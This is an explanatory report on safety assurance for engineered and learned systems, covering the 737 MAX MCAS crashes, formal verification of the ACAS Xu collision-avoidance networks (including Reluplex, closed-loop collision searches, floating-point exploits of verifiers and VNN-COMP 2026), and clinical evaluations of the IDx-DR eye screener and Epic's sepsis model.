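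Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning, on 29 October. Within two seconds of the first MCAS command, the captain pulled back on the control column, but he did not trim until the stabilizer had been moving for ten seconds. After the second command, he took eight seconds to trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these commands, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

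On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the FAA had instructed after the Lion Air crash, but the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down. With the motor off, pilots have to turn a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The flight recorder showed that the motor was working again shortly before the crash, and MCAS gave one more command. All 157 people on board died.

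Investigators disagree about the Ethiopian crew's role in the accident. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a single probable cause, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. It combines repeated MCAS commands, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, with an activation system that made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. French investigators also thought the report neglected the pilots' role, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

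The first Lion Air crew recovered, so recovery was possible in at least some conditions. But the "major" classification assumed that almost any crew would respond correctly and at once. If crews failed to do so only once in 100 times, the chance that at least two of three would lose the aircraft would be about 3 in 10,000. Three flights are a small sample, and investigators studied them because of the crashes, but the outcomes fit the assumption very poorly.

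KNKT also attributed the Lion Air crash to more than MCAS. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's report, including the reliance on one sensor.

### Who checked Boeing's assessment

A safety case is meant to convince someone other than the builder. In aviation, the builder also does part of the checking, because US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people at a manufacturer. Most regulators delegate in a similar way because they cannot employ enough specialists to examine every document. KNKT cites a 2011 government audit which found that such delegates at one manufacturer had made about 90 percent of the decisions on whether a new design met the rules.

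About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that acted for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's programmes. The office first delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to the Boeing organisation. It later delegated more, including the safety documents that covered MCAS, which it had initially kept.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread the description over several documents and had not updated the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. During certification, a reference to MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides on training did not fully understand MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs that Boeing employees working on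 the FAA's behalf had been under undue pressure.

The panel did not object to delegation as long as the regulator was sufficiently involved. The FAA had so few engineers that it depended on Boeing to point out what was new or risky. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, because a military tanker already had a version of it.

### A misapplied method or a limited one

One explanation of the crashes is that Boeing had adequate methods but applied them badly under commercial pressure. Boeing's design instructions required engineers to remove a hazard or build in protection against it before relying on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that engineers relied on pilots first, and that hazard assessments seemed to describe a finished design instead of shaping it. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the MAX as similar as possible to its predecessor, because airlines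 did not want to pay for the simulator training that larger differences could require. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Leveson's objection to examining parts one by one suggests that the methods were also flawed, because they miss interactions with people. Bloomfield and Rushby list the MAX among accidents that arise from unexpected interactions, though they acknowledge that a failed part sets off some of these accidents. Sensors failed on both MAX flights, but the MCAS software did what its requirements specified.

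The rules also directed attention away from the interaction between the angle sensors and MCAS. For a modified aircraft, certification covers the changes and the parts they affect. The sensors fell outside this scope because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS depended on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified aircraft. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and worried that other manufacturers had made the same assumptions.

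An earlier Airbus crash supports that worry. In 2009, the speed probes of Air France flight 447 became blocked over the Atlantic. French investigators concluded that the messages that followed did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. The fault was different, but again one failure produced a series of alerts that the pilots could not make sense of in time.

Analysts using STPA would have considered the case in which MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is not high, and asked what the pilots would believe. A pilot who does not know that MCAS exists, and who feels the stick shaker and sees two different speeds, may well suspect the speed instruments first. However, STPA does not provide an estimate of how many seconds the pilot will need. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots,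 and that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce.

Each explanation accounts for a different part of what went wrong. An ordinary FMEA would have been enough to find the reliance on one sensor. But Boeing did not have to do one because it had classed the failure as major, and that classification depended on an assumption about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. Better discipline alone would have left that assumption in place for the next design.

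### The repair and the new rules

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. The FAA's (2021) review of Boeing's changes lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It gives only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

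In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. When they significantly change an existing design, they must assess how failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment if the design changes again. The law also gives the FAA a role in choosing which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf, and prohibits manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

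The system-safety rule took longer. The FAA's main guidance on system-safety assessments dated from 1988, and an advisory group had recommended a revision in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed up the revision, and the agency issued the new rule in August 2024. The rule states the severity classes and their probability limits more explicitly, repeats the ban on catastrophic single failures, and adds limits on hidden faults that would leave an aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. Neither the act nor the rule sets a pilot response time in seconds, so manufacturers and the FAA still have to work out what is realistic for each failure.

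## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: proofs about a small learned system

A prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses neural networks to choose manoeuvres. Nobody wrote down the rules these networks follow, so a reviewer can't read them and object, as one could have with the rule engineers wrote for MCAS. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved several properties of the networks, and researchers have used the networks ever since to test methods for formally verifying neural networks.

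### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Every second it gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

The designers first calculated a score for each advisory in each of 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that the table needs more than 2 GB of memory even after heavy thinning. Certified aircraft computers are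 often old, and the team considered about 120 MB a workable size.

They therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. In the version the Stanford team verified, each network has 300 units, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. All 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB.

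In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000, against 1.47 for the table. An earlier set of 45 networks had a rate of 1.85, and the team had to change the training data to lower it. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation. For inputs that fall between the table's points, a network produces outputs that nobody has calculated in advance.

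### A requirement in five inputs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have. According to the third, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In this prototype the advisory with the lowest score wins, so the property reads:

```
if    1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800           (feet)
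      −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06         (radians from the drone's nose)
      relative heading ≥ 3.10          (radians; 3.14 is exactly opposite)
      drone's speed ≥ 980              (feet per second)
      intruder's speed ≥ 960           (feet per second)
then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions but for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every combination of values in those ranges, including those between the points of the table.

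### How the cases multiply

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on and is called active; otherwise it passes on zero and is called inactive. Once a verifier has fixed which units are active, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The verifier can then use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution.

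Take a network with one input x and two units a and b, like the one Katz and colleagues use as an illustration:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose the property is that the output y never exceeds 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. Each unit can be active or inactive, so there are four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Output y | Can y exceed 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 2 | x | No |
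| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any puzzle from a family of hard logic problems into a network and a property, so that a counterexample to the property solves the puzzle. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time, and a verifier that is fast on one network may be too slow to be useful on another of the same size.

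Their method, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice, partly by using bounds. If unit a is active, x cannot be negative, so the sum in unit b cannot be positive. Unit b must then be inactive, and the verifier does not need to split it into two cases. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

Reluplex also delays splitting. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the output of unit a to 0.5. That output no longer matches the unit's input, so the algorithm repairs the unit by raising x to 0.5. Unit b now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. All the values agree, so the algorithm has found a solution without splitting any unit. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

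### What held and what failed

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Held in 41 networks, undecided in 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks tested |
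| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: no "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Held in the one network tested |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Held in the one network tested |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Undecided in the one network tested |
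| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Counterexample in the one network tested |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Held in the one network tested |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Held in the one network tested |

The two properties with counterexamples led to opposite decisions. For property 2, the team concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably, because the property had not allowed for their strong bias toward the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. A verifier can show only that a network and a requirement do not match. Engineers then have to decide which of them is wrong, and here they could consult the table.

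Proofs were much harder when a property covered more situations. Property 3 concerns a narrow range of inputs, and Reluplex checked it on 42 networks in under eight hours. Property 7 covers every direction, heading and speed, and Reluplex ran out of time checking it on just one network. The team also tested whether small changes to a chosen input could alter the advisory. For one input, the proof took six seconds when each quantity could change by 0.01 on the test's scale, and four hours when it could change by 0.1.

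### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 is a sensible check, because "clear of conflict" would be clearly wrong in that situation. But a network can satisfy the property without preventing a collision. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways.

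Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a loop with the motion of the aircraft. Every second, the networks give an advisory, the drone turns, and the new positions become the next inputs. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

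Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. They divided all such collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the necessary advisory. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid.

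The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have been safe without the system, but the networks turned it back.

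Such encounters are rare. In random simulations of aircraft with no vertical separation, Bak and Tran found about one collision in every 88,000 encounters. This is compatible with the good average results of Julian and colleagues, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. The random simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. In 150 million of these encounters, no drone that collided was flying faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

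Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the guarantee would not help most drones. It also does not automatically apply to the original networks without rounding. They suggest keeping the rounding in the finished product, so that the network has a finite number of possible inputs and engineers can check it by running it on each one. The product would then behave like a large table again, but calculate the entries as needed instead of storing them. This check works for a network of any design, as long as it has few input variables.

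The collisions involve an early prototype, so they are not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. They do show how little the ten properties covered. All ten describe single outputs from a network, but the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over many outputs in a row.

### Rounding errors

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a finding that none exists depends on the verifier being right. Most verifiers analyze a slightly different network from the one that runs on the aircraft, because they treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round. Rounding means that two programs can get different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two fours together first and then adding the sum to 1,000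 gives 1,010.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to break a verifier's guarantees. They worked with two small image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove that small changes to it would not alter the network's answer.
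2. They had the verifier find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They altered the pixels of that picture by tiny random amounts, less than a millionth of the full brightness range, until rounding tipped the answer over.

Jia and Rinard tried 64 pictures on each of five common ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that the verifier had declared impossible. They deliberately chose pictures at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary photographs, but someone attacking a system can also choose its inputs.

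Jia and Rinard did not test the ACAS Xu networks, but Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding error, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged. Their program measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrects itself if the error is too large, which makes a false proof less likely but does not rule it out. A verifier can allow for rounding in its bounds, but the result then applies only to one way of doing the arithmetic. Another remedy is to build networks that compute in coarse steps, so that small differences in rounding disappear. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks.

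### Why the method fits vision poorly

The Stanford team could write ten properties because each input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity. An engineer who knows how aircraft fly can say what the network should advise at 1,500 feet. A network that uses a camera instead receives thousands of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula for the combinations that show a pedestrian.

Researchers therefore use a substitute called local robustness. They take a picture x that the network classifies correctly, choose a small number ε, and try to prove:

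```
for every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε:
      class(x′) = class(x)
```

This property requires a stable answer only near one picture, so a network can be provably robust on a thousand test pictures of pedestrians and still miss a pedestrian in a picture outside that collection. The permitted changes are also much smaller than those between real camera images. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and ε is often 1 or 2 steps on that scale. If a dark coat against a white wall moves by one pixel, some values change by more than 200 steps.

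Verification can also cover more natural changes, but so far only within narrow limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems in which a camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre through a room. Other problems attach an image generator to the front of the network. An engineer can then specify "a car at this distance" with a few numbers, which the generator turns into pictures. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so the generator becomes part of the trusted base.

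Even local robustness is hard to prove. One network in the competition's report was trained to be easier to verify. It classifies 84 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but a leading verifier could prove robustness to changes of up to 2 steps for only 66 percent of them. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

### How far the tools have come

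VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In July 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, now with a limit of 116 seconds each, although some originally took days to check.

The leading tools rely on bounds more than Reluplex did, and calculate them on graphics processors. In the two-unit example, x lies between −1 and 2, so a is at most 2, b is at most 1, and a quick bound on y is 3. That is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 2, so the tool splits the range of x at zero. The bound is then 2 on one side and 1 on the other, which completes the proof.

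AI now also writes verifiers. Stanley Bak, who had worked with Tran to find the ACAS Xu collisions, and Doug Wehbe built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but some of the properties to be proved about it allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are harder to verify, so the α,β-CROWN team shrank the networks to fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers for one set of problems about transformers that classify images. The problem set closest to chatbots concerns sentences in which, for example, a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier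 examines only a small network that classifies those numbers, so the proof does not cover the language model.

The figure of 94 percent also depends on which problems researchers chose to submit. On 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 5 percent undecided after 1,000 seconds per problem. For the hardest classifier, it left 14 percent undecided.

Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place, and 955 for a new tool with a late bug. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a working counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof can pass unnoticed, so the competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Isabelle/HOL checked the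 proof for seL4.

They also had to deal with rounding, so in 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software to make the result at least repeatable. They concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail on a different version.

### Standards for learned components

Airliner software has to satisfy DO-178C, and a neural network can meet parts of that standard without giving much assurance. The program that runs a network is mostly multiplications and additions in a loop, so one test exercises nearly every statement. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands of learned numbers, and an engineer cannot trace any one of them to a requirement.

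The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examined why engineers cannot reliably apply the existing standards to AI. It then drafted a standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists later targets for companion reports on human factors and information security (December 2026) and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (June 2027).

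SAE Update (2024) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both had liaisons on the committee, and that members had compared the draft with EASA's guidance on machine learning. That guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside a person, but not yet more independent ones. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that engineers freeze after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The ACAS Xu networks are the first kind, so a regulator can at least assess the same network that will fly.

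Outside aviation, the ISO/IEC 22440 series has a similar purpose for AI in safety functions, such as stopping a machine when somebody reaches into it. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. They need additional methods for the second, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third.

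Formal proof can supply some of the evidence these standards call for when the inputs have a physical meaning. Three networks that Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, contributed to VNN-COMP estimate how much working life a part has left. The company's engineers can require that the estimate move in the right direction as a sensor reading changes, or that it stay within a set range under certain conditions. Engineers have no comparable requirement to prove for a network that recognises pedestrians, so they have to rely on tests and on monitors around the network.

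## Medical prediction models: an eye-screening device and a sepsis alarm

Specifying what a diseased eye looks like in a photograph is as hard as specifying what a pedestrian looks like. For software that reads eye photographs, the FDA accepts a clinical trial instead of a proof. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no clinician has to review. It was the first such product in any field of medicine. In the same year Epic Systems released an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly tested it.

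### A trial in ten primary care offices

This eye damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. With IDx-DR, a primary care office can do the first check itself. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks that they are sharp and show the right area. Separate detectors then search for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A final model combines their outputs into a positive or negative result for more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

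Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial that supported the authorisation. In 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote without knowing the software's results.

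IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, so the procedure had to keep the company at a distance. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and withheld the results from IDx until the end. The team had also discussed its targets with the FDA beforehand. These are the results for the 819 participants with complete data:

| Result from IDx-DR | Experts found more than mild retinopathy | Experts found none or only mild |
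|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 556 of 621. After statistical adjustment, the published figures are 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, against targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. Specificity needed adjusting because the team had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases.

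The estimate of sensitivity is rough because it is based on only 198 cases. Its 95 percent interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value could be below the target. The formal rule for success was looser than the targets. It required the trial only to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent.

IDx-DR missed 25 people, but it caught 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight. In earlier studies, eye specialists who looked directly into the eye caught 33 to 73 percent of cases, as judged on the same grading scale. Many of the patients IDx-DR is meant for would otherwise have had no eye examination.

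An almost identical version had caught 97 percent of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points partly to poorer photographs from newly trained staff and to a less selected group of patients, both forms of distribution shift. But the trial also used a stricter standard. Its expert readers had a wider, three-dimensional view and could find disease that did not show in the software's pictures, whereas the readers in the laboratory study had graded the same flat pictures as the software.

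### The conditions on the label

A trial result is an average, and it applies to later patients only if they, their photographs and the software resemble those in the trial, so the FDA wrote much of this requirement into the authorisation. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. This intended use serves as the device's operational design domain. It fits in two sentences because IDx-DR has a single task. The uses of a general-purpose chatbot could not be listed so briefly. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the device.

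A clinic can use the same software under different conditions from the trial's. In the trial, where 24 percent of participants had the disease, 73 percent of positive results were correct. In a group where only 5 percent have it, only a third of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, and most of the resulting appointments would be unnecessary.

The FDA also warns that IDx-DR does not detect any other disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. The software worked as designed, but a patient who took a negative result to mean that their eyes were healthy could have been wrong.

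Even "retinopathy" needs a fixed definition, because a device's measured sensitivity depends on how the disease is graded. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91 percent when specialists used one grading scale and 68 percent when they used another.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's records software covers 54 percent of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and the sepsis model is part of that software. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking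 Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of at least 0.76 in its information sheet, but the team measured 0.63.

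With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent. It caught the other 843, so about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model caught 33 percent of cases, compared with the 18 percent expected from flagging the same number of stays at random. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught, which leaves one useful alert for every 38 stays flagged.

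### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the team had tested a hypothetical set-up, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said hospitals have to tune the model before using it.

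A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would then miss more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed. The AUC would stay the same because it summarises performance across all thresholds. The first version had fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, so a different threshold could not improve how it ranked patients.

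Another part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Tech Brew (2021) reports that Epic had trained the model to predict when doctors would bill for treating sepsis, which does not always match when symptoms first appear. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The labels used in training are a learned component's specification, and here they were based on billing.

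Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection. When Michigan researchers later evaluated the model using only data from before treatment or tests, it did no better than chance.

Its accuracy varied widely between hospitals too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

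In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system they used the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases:

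| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version's AUC at these sites was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version did better at each. But a hospital cannot copy another's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. False alerts also remain common. At each site, about three quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The last column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score at that stage, so the alarm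 gives no reliable warning for these patients.

The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because it counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to the second version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts save lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

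### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Both products need suitable data from the people who use them. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a clinic cannot easily supply it, by observing and interviewing nurses who used Google's retinopathy software at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The software had been more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

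Like IDx-DR, the software rejected photographs too poor to grade. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed the picture showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

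In the IDx-DR trial, only 4 percent of participants had no usable photographs by the end. Staff could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops, wait up to half an hour and try three more times. Only 65 percent of participants had usable photographs at the first attempt, and 24 percent needed the drops. A busy clinic that skipped these steps would reject many more patients, even with the same camera and software.

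Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is diagnostically cautious, but it can cost a patient without a car a day's wages. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs and the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary.

The software was accurate when the photographs were good enough. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7 percent accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model.

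### Changing a model after authorisation

Freezing a model keeps its trial evidence applicable but leaves its faults uncorrected. When the makers of IDx-DR updated it in 2022, they needed a new clearance from the FDA. As evidence, they ran the new version on data from the original trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent (Innolitics, 2022). This is a fair way to compare two versions, but it doesn't show how the new one performs on new patients or in new clinics. Developers who keep reusing one set of test data can also gradually fit their product to it.

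The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes another route, in which the manufacturer's original application includes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance also explains which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

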